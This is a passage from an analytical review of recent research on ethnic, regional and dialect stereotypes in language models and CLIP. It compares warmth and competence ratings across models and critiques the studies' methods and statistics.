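The researchers took the names from population databases and from the rosters of academic and music competitions. They acknowledge that people on such rosters tend to come from richer families. They expect this bias to be similar for every group, but access to competitions differs between countries. The rosters are also an awkward source for a question about maths competitions, because a model may have seen lists of past contestants. Recombining first names and surnames separates most real people from their results, though a model could still partly associate a surname with those results.

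*Name of Thrones* left out Black names because many Black Americans have surnames that are indistinguishable from White ones. The 2026 study includes Black names but doesn't describe how it handled this overlap. If the surnames are not distinctive, the difference between Black and White scores depends mostly on the first names, whereas both the first name and the surname clearly indicate ethnicity in a Chinese or Thai name.

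The study also attributes the contrast between the models to their countries of origin, calling GPT Western-centric and DeepSeek Sinocentric. But it tested only one model from each country, so it can't separate the effect of nationality from that of training data or method. Models from the same country can also differ, as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 did on Chinese and Indian names in 2025. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models were closer to American than to Chinese cultural values, even though their developer is Chinese. DeepSeek's ratings for Chinese names were consistently high, but the cause is uncertain.

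The study appeared in July 2026, but OpenAI and DeepSeek released these models in 2024, and newer models may respond differently to a change of language. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), GPT-5.4 adapted the values in its advice to the country a user named, and switching to the user's language made no significant difference. Claude's advice became more collectivist in the user's language, while Gemini's moved towards personal autonomy. That experiment measured values, so it doesn't show whether newer models' ethnic rankings still change with the script.

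Giving a model only a name probably makes the effect of names look larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the model has nothing else to base its answer on. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) added Indian names to full résumés and found no overall evidence that the name changed the score, although some combinations of model and job may still have been affected. All the names were Indian, so the test doesn't show whether a full résumé would also remove the differences between ethnic groups.

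## Ratings of people from 34 Chinese regions

Jiayuan Di, Haoyi Yang and colleagues (July 2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, compared how three Chinese and three American models released that year rated people from China's 34 provincial-level regions. They measured warmth with four ordinary traits, whereas the study of names used authenticity.

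A region is only a rough stand-in for an ethnic group. The Han make up about 91% of China's population, so comparing ratings of people from Shanghai and Sichuan mostly means comparing ratings of two groups of Han people. Ratings of people from the five autonomous regions, which China set up for minorities, are better evidence about ethnic stereotypes, but those regions also have mixed populations.

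### Two tasks

The Chinese models were Qwen3.7-Plus, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The American ones were GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

In the first task, a prompt in Chinese asked for the model's "default impression" of a region's residents on one trait, from 1 to 5. The warmth traits were friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring, and the competence traits were capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition. The questionnaire in StereoMap asked how society sees a group, so the answers here are closer to the model's own judgement, although the model could still be repeating a familiar stereotype.

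In the second task, the model answered nine questions, each of which required it to choose between two people from different regions. Three questions were about education. In three about work, the model guessed which person was more likely to have a certain job. In the three social questions, it picked a romantic partner, a project partner, and someone to trust with an important matter. The education and social questions described the two people as identical apart from their region.

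Each model compared every pair of regions in both orders, which makes 10,098 questions. A region's score is the share of its comparisons that it won. The researchers ran both tasks five times and averaged the results.

### How much the warmth ratings vary

Di and colleagues measured a model's bias as the standard deviation of its ratings across the 34 regions. This measure is zero if every region gets the same rating and grows as the ratings spread out.

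| Model | Friendliness | Sociability | Trustworthiness | Caring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

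Some gaps between regions are large. GLM rated people from Sichuan 5.0 for friendliness and people from Shanghai 2.1. Claude's widest gap on any warmth trait was 1.5 points, for sociability.

Trustworthiness varied least of the four traits in every model. Competence ratings varied more than warmth ratings overall, as in the American and German surveys of people, and ambition varied most.

Each of the three Chinese models rated the regions further apart than any American model did, on both warmth and competence. Average warmth across the regions was similar, between 3.58 and 3.88 for the Chinese models and between 3.64 and 3.80 for the American ones. The Chinese models may have learned more from Chinese discussions of regional character, but three models from each country are too few to show that country of origin caused the difference.

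### Agreement between the models

The models ranked the regions similarly. The Spearman correlation between two models averaged .76 for warmth and .88 for competence, and was positive for every pair. Averaged over the six models, Shandong (4.25), Sichuan (4.21) and Inner Mongolia (4.17) had the highest warmth ratings, and Shanghai (3.01), Hong Kong (3.15) and Beijing (3.21) had the lowest.

The average correlation between the models' ratings was about .79 for both friendliness and sociability but only .51 for trustworthiness. This is partly because the trustworthiness ratings are so close together that a small difference can move a region several places in the ranking.

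Chinese and American models ranked people from the 34 regions similarly for warmth. The Chinese models' rankings correlated with each other at .83 on average, and with the American models' at .76. The average correlation was lowest among the American models (.68), and the lowest for any pair was .59, between GPT and Claude. Models from both countries have probably learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement doesn't show that the stereotypes are accurate.

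### Richer regions and the trade-off with competence

Regions with a larger economy got higher competence ratings and slightly lower warmth ratings. Across the 31 mainland regions, GDP correlated with competence at .81 and with warmth at -.33, averaged over the models. The warmth correlation ranged from -.11 for GPT to -.54 for Gemini. Only Gemini and GLM (-.40) had warmth correlations that were significant at the 5% level, which with 31 regions requires a correlation of about .36 in either direction.

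The link between GDP and warmth also depends on the trait. The models tended to rate people from regions with higher GDP as less friendly and less caring (correlations of about -.41 and -.35). The correlation was weaker for trustworthiness (-.17) and almost zero for sociability.

GDP here means a region's total output, so a populous province can rank high without being rich. Correlations with income per person were similar, averaging .68 for competence and -.31 for warmth. The link between competence and wealth fits the stereotype content model, in which people infer ability from status. The study didn't measure competition, so it can't test that model's explanation of coldness.

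In all six models, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. The correlation was -.56 for Gemini, -.55 for GLM and -.54 for Qwen. It was weakest for GPT, at -.16, and not significant. The models rated each trait separately, so this trade-off can't come from the kind of scoring formula used on embeddings.

Di and colleagues call the pattern human-like because people often hold mixed stereotypes. But in the closest Chinese survey, in which Ji and colleagues had students rate 41 social groups, warmth and competence were positively correlated (+.585). The correlation was raised by groups such as criminals and drug addicts, who scored low on both, and scientists and firemen, who scored high on both. No Chinese region has a reputation as extreme as theirs. The proper comparison is with Chinese people's ratings of the same 34 regions, which neither study collected.

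The researchers also repeated the ratings, but not the choices, in English. Each model's English and Chinese rankings correlated at .75 or higher on both dimensions, and at more than .90 for competence in GPT and Claude. GLM's ratings were lower in English, by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence, but their order was much the same. These rankings changed much less between languages than the authenticity rankings of names did, perhaps because "friendly" is easier to translate than "authentic" and because a region's name makes clear where someone comes from.

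### The five autonomous regions

The table gives each autonomous region's warmth score, averaged over the four traits. The population shares are 2020 census figures from the Hong Kong Education Bureau's *Our Country’s Ethnic Minorities and Their Geographical Distribution*.

| Region | Largest groups | Qwen | GLM | DeepSeek | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibet | Tibetan 86%, Han 12% | 3.88 | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 4.25 |
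| Xinjiang | Uyghur 45%, Han 42% | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.88 | 4.13 |
| Inner Mongolia | Han 79%, Mongolian 18% | 4.50 | 4.05 | 4.13 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Ningxia | Han 64%, Hui 35% | 3.88 | 3.51 | 3.25 | 3.70 | 3.68 | 4.25 |
| Guangxi | Han 62%, Zhuang 31% | 4.13 | 3.68 | 3.75 | 4.10 | 3.58 | 3.88 |
| All 34 regions | | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.80 | 3.64 | 3.79 |

The models did not rate people from any of the five regions as cold. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang scored above average for warmth in every model, and Tibet did in every model except Qwen, which rated it average. Ningxia scored below average in three models, most clearly in DeepSeek.

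Tibet is the only region where one ethnic minority makes up a large majority of residents. Han people are the majority in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Guangxi, and are nearly as numerous as Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A model asked about "residents of Inner Mongolia" may base its answer on a stereotype of Mongolian herders, but the prompt doesn't show whether it does. Many members of these minorities live in other regions, such as Tibetans in Qinghai and Sichuan.

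Averaging the four traits hides a contrast between Tibet and Xinjiang. Their overall warmth scores (4.02 and 4.04 across the six models) and friendliness ratings are almost the same. But the models rated people from Tibet low on sociability (3.24) and high on trustworthiness (4.26), second only to people from Shandong. They rated people from Xinjiang high on sociability (4.25) and slightly below average on trustworthiness (3.62).

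All five regions were rated below average on competence, and Tibet (2.79) was roughly tied with Hainan for the lowest rating. Stereotypes of high warmth and low competence are associated with pity, so a model that describes Tibetans kindly could still fail to select them for a job.

### How choices magnify a small preference

Claude had the narrowest spread in its warmth ratings and one of the widest in its choices. The standard deviation of its choice scores averaged 0.28 over the nine questions, the same as Qwen's. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and question, one region won all its comparisons and another lost all of them.

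These figures can't show that the models are more biased when they choose than when they rate, because a choice records which person the model prefers but not by how much. In the invented example below, a model always picks the person from the region it rates higher.

| Region | Ratings from a nearly neutral model | Ratings from a strongly biased model | Share of comparisons won, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
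| A | 3.52 | 5.00 | 100% |
| B | 3.51 | 3.00 | 50% |
| C | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0% |

The two models have identical choice scores, although the first hardly distinguishes between the regions. A large spread in choices therefore shows that a model's preferences are consistent, but they may still be tiny.

The standard deviation of the choice scores also has a ceiling of 0.30, which a model reaches if it always follows a fixed ranking of the 34 regions. The six models' averages were all close to this ceiling, between 0.26 and 0.28, so the study's ranking of them on this measure means little.

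Other research shows the same effect outside regional bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions. When scored separately on a 10-point scale, the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, and on repeated trials they went against their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that models comparing two responses tend not to call a tie even when the quality is identical, and that irrelevant features affect their judgments more than when they score each response separately.

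Comparing people seems to bring out social bias too. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less likely to make biased decisions when it assessed people one at a time, although some bias remained.

Another possible explanation for Claude's results is that its training taught it to give bland ratings without removing the underlying preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, gives this as a reason to use forced choices, which don't allow a noncommittal answer. Di and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Adding "no preference" as an answer would help to distinguish between them, since a model with only a slight preference should choose it often.

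Forced choices are still relevant to real decisions, because an employer with one vacancy has to choose. But the study gave the models no information besides region. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so a slight regional preference would matter mainly between people who are otherwise similar.

### What the social choices measure

The answers to the three social questions resembled competence ratings more than warmth ratings, although the questions seem to test warmth. Models tended to choose regions with higher incomes more often, with an average correlation of .72, whereas their warmth ratings correlated negatively with income.

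In Claude's published scores, the share of comparisons a region won on the trust question correlated at only about .28 with how trustworthy Claude rated its people, and at about .56 with how capable Claude rated them. The wording probably contributed to this, because Claude was asked which person was more trustworthy "to handle the matter", and people trust someone with an important task partly because they think that person can do it. But Claude was also told that the two candidates had the same ability, so it either ignored this or relied on some other association with richer regions.

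The order of the candidates may also have affected some of the scores. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which tested models as judges of recorded speech, found strong order effects in several of them and warns that these can look like real preferences unless researchers average over both orders. Di and colleagues used both orders for this reason. Yet Qwen's scores for choosing a project partner almost exactly follow the order of the regions in their paper (.96), falling from .97 for Beijing, listed first, to .03 for Taiwan, listed last. DeepSeek's scores also follow that order closely (.92).

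Some of this could be genuine, because the list starts with the capital and puts most of the poorer western regions near the end. But Hong Kong, also near the end, won 9% of its comparisons in Qwen and 97% in Claude. A preference for the first candidate should cancel out if both orders of each pair count equally.

The published scores may not count each comparison separately. Each region had 66 comparisons per question, yet nearly all the scores are whole multiples of 1/33 or 1/32. Either the models almost never changed their answer when the order of the two regions changed, or the researchers reduced each pair of regions to a single result before calculating the scores. The second seems more likely, and it would count a narrow majority as an outright win. The paper doesn't describe this step, so the project-partner scores for Qwen and DeepSeek need checking before anyone relies on them.

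### Xinjiang and Tibet in the choices

The five autonomous regions did much worse in the social choices than in the warmth ratings. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Region | Rating for trustworthiness | Comparisons won, trust | Comparisons won, romantic partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibet | 4.26 | 28% | 6% |
| Xinjiang | 3.62 | 6% | 9% |
| Inner Mongolia | 4.07 | 59% | 34% |
| Ningxia | 3.85 | 20% | 17% |
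| Guangxi | 3.55 | 25% | 31% |
| All 34 regions | 3.69 | 50% | 50% |

The ratings and choices differ most for Xinjiang. Every model rated its people's trustworthiness within a quarter of a point of its own average. But when the models had to choose whom to trust, DeepSeek never chose the person from Xinjiang, Qwen, GPT and Claude each did so in 3% of comparisons, GLM in 9% and Gemini in 20%. These figures show that the models very consistently put Xinjiang at or near the bottom, which isn't apparent from the ratings alone. They don't show intense distrust, because choices magnify small preferences.

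Low income can't fully explain Xinjiang's low trust ratings. Jilin and Heilongjiang, in the north-east, have smaller economies than Xinjiang and nearly the same income per person, yet they won 60% and 54% of the trust comparisons. Both come early in the list, so order may have helped them in some models, but their gap with Xinjiang is also large in Claude, where they won 52% and 61%.

Prejudice against Uyghurs may have lowered Xinjiang's scores, as may reports of political unrest or a general association between the region and danger. A region can also score badly without a large minority population. Henan is overwhelmingly Han, yet it won only 14% of its trust comparisons. To separate the effects of region and ethnicity, researchers could state both and compare a Han person from Xinjiang with a Uyghur from Xinjiang and a Uyghur from Shanghai.

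## Annotation and summaries where ethnicity is only a cue

The regional study asked models about the people of named regions. In ordinary use, models more often work on text that someone has written, where a first name or a turn of phrase may be the only sign of ethnicity. Researchers, for example, use models to annotate text, giving thousands of posts or interviews labels such as "angry" or "trustworthy". *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether such cues change the labels, using more than four million judgements from 19 models.

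### Changing only the name

For the first experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 self-introductions, each with a named greeting and two bland sentences, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each model received pairs of these texts that were identical except that one had a White name and the other had an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. Törnberg also excluded words related to the traits, so a consistent difference in the labels must come from the names.

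The model then labeled each of 39 descriptions, such as "aggressive" or "sociable", as true or not true of the person. It had to answer yes if it rated the description at least 51% likely to be true. The result for each description is a gap in percentage points. If a model labeled 6% of the Black versions aggressive and 5% of the White ones, the gap would be +1.

The table shows the main results for warmth. The last column counts the models whose own gap was statistically significant after correcting for the experiment's 2,964 tests. Törnberg doesn't sort the traits into sociability and morality, so the second column is an interpretation based on the stereotype content model.

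| Names and trait | Closest part of warmth | Average gap | Models in that direction | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aggressive | Low morality | +1.2 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Black, gossipy | Low morality | +1.9 | 18 of 19 | 2 |
| Black, sociable | Sociability | +1.7 | 16 of 19 | 1 |
| Black, nurturing | Both | +1.4 | 17 of 19 | 1 |
| Asian, warm | Both | -2.5 | 18 of 19 | 0 |
| Asian, sociable | Sociability | -4.0 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
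| Arab, angry | Low sociability | -2.4 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
| Arab, gossipy | Low morality | +1.2 | 16 of 19 | 1 |
| Hispanic, nurturing | Both | +1.7 | 17 of 19 | 1 |
| Hispanic, trustworthy | Morality | -1.7 | 14 of 19 | 1 |

The gaps are consistent in direction but small. If the pairs were divided evenly, the total number of responses implies that most models judged about 750 pairs for each trait and minority group, so a gap of 1.2 points is a net difference of nine "aggressive" labels. No model had a significant gap on "warm" for any group.

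Chance is unlikely to explain why 18 of the 19 models agree. If each model's direction were an independent coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 13,000 tries. But the models aren't independent, because they learned from similar text and judged the same names. Their agreement therefore shows that they react similarly to these names, but not which feature of the names they react to.

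Names may signal more than ethnicity. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, warn that no test based on names can fully separate race from social class and from how familiar a name is. Törnberg's list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older and therefore more nurturing woman. The Arab list includes Rajesh, an Indian name. Törnberg also used an embedding model to choose the names most distinctive of each group, so the average person's name would probably have a weaker effect.

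The yes-or-no format makes the gaps harder to interpret. A name that raises a model's estimated probability that someone is aggressive from 50% to 52% changes the answer, while one that raises it from 5% to 40% does not. A small gap could therefore come from small shifts for many people or from large shifts that seldom cross the threshold for a yes.

The texts also give a model little information besides the name. Törnberg describes them as 80 to 200 words long, but the published template has only three short sentences.

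### Aggression as a sign of low warmth

Törnberg lists "aggressive" and "gossipy" under character, separately from a set of warmth and social traits that includes "warm", "sociable" and "trustworthy". But in the stereotype content model, warmth is about intentions. An aggressive person seems ready to harm others, so "aggressive" belongs at the cold end of the warmth scale and is closer to morality than to sociability.

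"Aggressive" can also mean forceful, as in an aggressive salesman. That sense is closer to assertiveness, which is part of competence. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, point out that students in the Princeton studies begun in 1933 linked aggression more with White Americans than with Black Americans. The students may have meant drive rather than violence.

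In the models' ratings, "aggressive" seems to mean hostile rather than forceful. Most of the models rated people with Black names as less confident (-1.7 points) and less ambitious (-1.9), and the gap for "dominant" was close to zero (+0.4). If "aggressive" meant forceful, ratings for those traits should have risen with it.

People with Black names seemed both sociable and gossipy. The two traits are compatible because gossiping requires company but also involves betraying confidences. This combination resembles the Italian stereotype of Southerners as more sociable but less moral, though the evidence here is weaker because no model rated people with Black names as significantly more or less trustworthy.

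For Black names, the largest reported gap was on self-discipline, which is closer to competence than to warmth. This gap averaged -6.0 points, five times the gap for aggression, and was significant in seven models.

The ratings for Asian names come closer to a familiar stereotype, the American view of Asians as able but aloof. Most models rated people with these names as more intelligent (+4.3) and less sociable, but most also rated them as slightly less competent (-1.9) and less confident (-3.6), which fits the stereotype less well. As in the earlier survey of attitudes to Asian Americans, the lower warmth was in sociability, and no model rated them as significantly less trustworthy.

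The results for Arab and Hispanic names fit the usual stereotypes less closely. The models rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with White names, and only 7 of 19 models rated them as more aggressive. For both groups, most models gave higher ratings for intelligence.

### The same words in another dialect

In the second experiment, Törnberg kept the content the same and changed the dialect. The experiment used 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own consistent grammar. Törnberg made the AAVE versions by applying a fixed list of features, such as "ain't" and double negatives. The prompts didn't mention race or dialect.

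All 19 models called the AAVE messages angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points, and the gap was significant in nine of them. Eighteen models also called the messages toxic more often, by 9.1 points. Both labels suggest hostility, although they describe a message and not its author's general character.

The gaps for traits related to competence and status were much larger. The share of texts judged to have a "professional tone" fell by 77.4 points, and the share judged to be by an "educated speaker" fell by 68.8. Part of the gap in professional tone may reflect a judgement about formality, since a reader can find a text informal without thinking less of the writer. Formality is a weaker explanation for the 17.9-point drop for intelligence. The experiment didn't include "warm", "sociable" or "trustworthy", so it provides more evidence about competence than about warmth.

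All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points, but AAVE lowered the rating by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily find by swapping names. Morla and colleagues also found a small hiring disadvantage for White men's names. A model that passes a test for hiring bias may therefore still label the same applicants aggressive.

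Kondapally and colleagues tested more traits related to warmth. They used 2,019 real AAVE tweets, which crowd-workers had rewritten in Standard American English, and asked three models to rate the content of both versions from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores when the models saw the two versions side by side, with the standard version first.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
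|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.39 / 2.73 | 1.20 / 2.28 | 1.96 / 2.47 |
| Rudeness | 2.37 / 3.15 | 1.87 / 2.24 | 2.06 / 2.64 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Calmness | 2.80 / 2.53 | 3.00 / 2.58 | 3.21 / 2.73 |

All three models rated the AAVE versions colder on every trait. The mean of 1.20 for GPT-4o-mini is probably a misprint, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 1.08, and scores between 1 and 5 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.87. The crowd-workers may have softened some tweets as they rewrote them, in which case part of the difference in ratings would reflect a real difference in warmth between the texts. Törnberg's fixed list of grammatical changes makes such softening less likely.

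The gaps were mostly smaller when the models rated each tweet separately. In DeepSeek-V3, comparing the versions side by side increased the standardised gap by 52% on average. Ratings of single texts may therefore understate the gaps that appear when a model ranks applicants.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured associations without asking for a rating. They gave ten open-weight models 260 statements in different varieties of English and calculated how likely each model was to describe the speaker with a given adjective. When the models described a possible neighbour, African American Vernacular English raised the probability of "shady" by 74%. For a possible roommate, "aggressive" was among the adjectives whose probability rose most. The models linked Nigerian Pidgin more with "corrupt" and "foreign". "Shady" and "corrupt" are about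 morality, but "foreign" isn't a warmth trait.

These percentages are the extremes. On average, the differences between dialects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the differences from swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Some opposite traits also became more likely together. For example, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which isn't a coherent stereotype.

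Abdullah and Orji's published figures don't support their further claim that the models treat speakers of Nigerian Standard English as competent but not warm. They base the claim on overall scores, in which the models favoured these speakers as tenants but penalised them as neighbours and roommates. Those scores average positive and negative adjectives together, so using fewer negative words counts as a penalty. Negative words were less likely for Nigerian Standard English than for Standard American English in all three settings, and positive words were also slightly more likely in the roommate setting.

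### Developers, size and release date

Törnberg's 19 models come from nine developers in the United States, Europe and China. Eight are from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, and each of the other six developers has only one. A difference between, say, Meta and Mistral could therefore be specific to the two models tested and not hold for the developers' other models.

The gaps vary between models more in size than in direction. In the dialect experiment, the gap for professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points across models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had significant gaps on 15 of the 16 traits. It never predicted that the author of a standard text had been in prison, but it made that prediction for 22% of the AAVE texts.

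Törnberg didn't analyse the results by size or release date, and the sizes of most of the 19 models aren't public. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, so at least seven of OpenAI's eight models, which range from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5, must have done so. All eight also rated AAVE messages as angrier. Larger and newer models therefore shared the bias, although the gaps in their ratings may have been smaller.

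Other research gives little reason to expect that size alone will help. Abdullah and Orji summarise an earlier dialect study in which larger models were no less prejudiced against AAVE. Training on human feedback didn't reduce the prejudice either, and it widened the difference between models' descriptions of Black people when a prompt named their race and their judgments of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes the same contrast, with uniformly positive portrayals for a stated race and negative ones for dialect. When Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect in side-by-side comparisons, however, the gaps in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 grew, so naming a dialect may not trigger the same caution as naming a race.

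Missing answers make some comparisons between developers less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 69.6% of the questions about names, and the three Gemini models gave usable answers to between 75% and 80% of the questions about dialect. Törnberg attributes the gaps to refusals on negative traits in one passage and to trouble with the answer format in another. If refusals were the cause, the most answers are missing for traits such as aggression.

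Ethnicity cues don't affect every task. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable racial disparity in open-weight models that assessed pain, but it limits this result to short tasks with clear cues. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels stating an author's ethnicity generally had no stable effect on how models judged the author's text. Neither task required models to judge anyone's character, where a warmth stereotype would be most likely to appear.

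Even a gap of one or two points can matter in annotation, because a model may label millions of texts and always err in the same direction. Other systems may then learn from those labels. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng study this risk for hate-speech detectors trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3.

### Summaries of life stories

A summary leaves a model more freedom than a yes-or-no label, both in what to include and in how to phrase it. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small models summarise interviews in which 154 Americans described the main chapters of their lives. About 43% of the participants were Black and 57% were White. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

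The main prompt didn't state the speaker's race or gender, though the stories often contained clues. Each model wrote five summaries of each interview, and the researchers scored the summaries and the original transcripts for warmth by projecting their words onto a warmth direction. They measured the change as follows:

change = 2 × (summary - transcript) / (|summary| + |transcript|)

The bars mean that minus signs are ignored. A positive result means that the summary scored as warmer than the speaker's own words.

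In all three models, summarising raised warmth significantly more for Black men than for at least one other group. The same was true of Black women in Llama 3.2 3B. White men had the largest relative increases in competence. Subbiah and colleagues interpret this pattern as matching the stereotype of Black people as warm but less competent. However, American students in the 2002 research placed Black people in the middle on both dimensions, so the match depends on which research is used for comparison.

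### Where the raters and the scores disagreed

To check the scores, a doctoral student and two undergraduates in psychology read eight of the interviews in full, two from each combination of race and gender. They rated the warmth of each summary's tone from 1 (cold or clinical) to 4 (warm). Each average in the table covers four interviewees.

| Model | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
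| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.75 | 2.83 | 3.21 | 2.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.79 | 2.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

The projection showed warmth rising most clearly for Black men, but the raters found summaries of men colder than those of women in every model. They also found Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of Black people colder than those of White people. The racial differences in the other two models were negligible.

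Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures don't align exactly but argue that both reveal harmful portrayals of Black people and men. This reads too much into the scores, because if extra warmth counts as a stereotype and a lack of warmth as a negative portrayal, almost any difference would confirm the bias.

Both measures could still be correct, because the projection measures a change and the raters judged the finished summary. Here are two invented interviewees:

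| | Transcript | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interviewee | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Second interviewee | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The first interviewee's warmth score rises far more from transcript to summary, but their summary is still colder than the second interviewee's. Publishing the transcript and summary scores separately would show whether this happened.

Another weakness of the formula is that it gives the maximum change, 2, whenever the transcript's score is negative and the summary's is positive. A move from -0.01 to 0.01 counts as much as one from -0.50 to 0.50, so a few texts close to zero could dominate a group's average.

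The two measures also define warmth differently. The raters judged whether the narrator's tone was warm, while the stereotype content model is about whether a person seems well-intentioned. A summary can describe a kind man in a clinical tone. The projection reflects the words in the text, so a summary that often mentions family and faith might score as warm even if its tone is flat. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) defined warmth for its human judges as being good-natured, trustworthy, friendly and sincere, which is closer to the stereotype content model. Those judges mostly agreed on which of two messages was warmer.

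The ratings aren't a reliable standard either, since there were only eight interviews and the raters chose the same answer only 58% of the time. The published averages cover race and gender separately, so they don't include a figure for Black men, the group with the clearest result in the projection.

The small sample also limits what the study can show about model size. Raters found racial stereotypes in 4% of the summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and 10% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, and rated the smaller model's tone as warmer. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more capable models may learn subtler biases. But the two models also come from different releases, and a handful of ratings could account for the gap.

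Averaging warmth over a whole summary can also hide a serious error. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities and having few positive encounters with White people. A model summarised this as "hatred for white people". The phrase misrepresents a lack of contact as hostility, but a few words would barely change the average for a summary of several sentences.

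## Faces judged by the image-matching model CLIP

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly CLIP, OpenAI's image-matching model, links faces with warm and cold traits. They used computer-generated faces so they could change a person's race or smile while keeping nearly everything else the same. CLIP's scores differed by race and gender, but much of the difference may not be about warmth.

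### How CLIP compares a face with a sentence

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Researchers usually measure how well an image and a sentence match by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling each to length 1.

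During training, CLIP processes a batch of images and captions together and learns to match each image with its own caption. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the formula. For one image, it is:

loss = -log [exp(own match / τ) / sum of exp(match / τ) over all captions in the batch]

Here, "match" is the cosine similarity, and τ is a number that controls how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a batch has only two captions. If the image's similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other, the fraction in brackets is 0.993 and the loss is close to zero. If both similarities are 0.30, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts both encoders to lower this loss and a second loss for matching each caption with its image.

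Once CLIP is trained, a researcher can use it to compare any photo of a face with the caption "a photo of a friendly person". CLIP gives every pair a similarity score and can't refuse, so this test avoids the missing answers that affected several chatbot studies. But, like the projections used on text, it gives a score even when nothing in the picture shows whether the person is friendly.

### The trait words and the neutral prompt

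Hausladen and colleagues took words from the stereotype content model and from the rival model by Koch and colleagues, who call warmth "communion". They used eight word lists in all, three of which concern warmth.

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Warmth | warm, trustworthy, friendly, honest, likeable, sincere |
| Positive communion | trustworthy, sincere, friendly, benevolent, likable, altruistic |
| Negative communion | untrustworthy, dishonest, unfriendly, threatening, unpleasant, egoistic |

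The researchers put each word into four short templates and averaged the results over the templates and the words in each list. All three lists mix words about sociability with words about morality, and the researchers published no results for individual words. A low warmth score could therefore come from "friendly", "honest" or the whole list.

CLIP also matched faces from some groups better with "a photo of a person", which has no trait word. Faces of Asian women had the highest similarity with such neutral prompts and faces of Black men the lowest. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each face's similarity with the neutral prompt from its similarity with the trait prompt.

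The correction can reverse a ranking, and comparing opposite words can reverse it again, as these invented faces show.

| | Face A | Face B |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| "Friendly person" | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| "Unfriendly person" | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Friendly minus neutral | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Unfriendly minus neutral | -0.005 | 0.012 |
| Friendly minus unfriendly | 0.015 | 0.003 |

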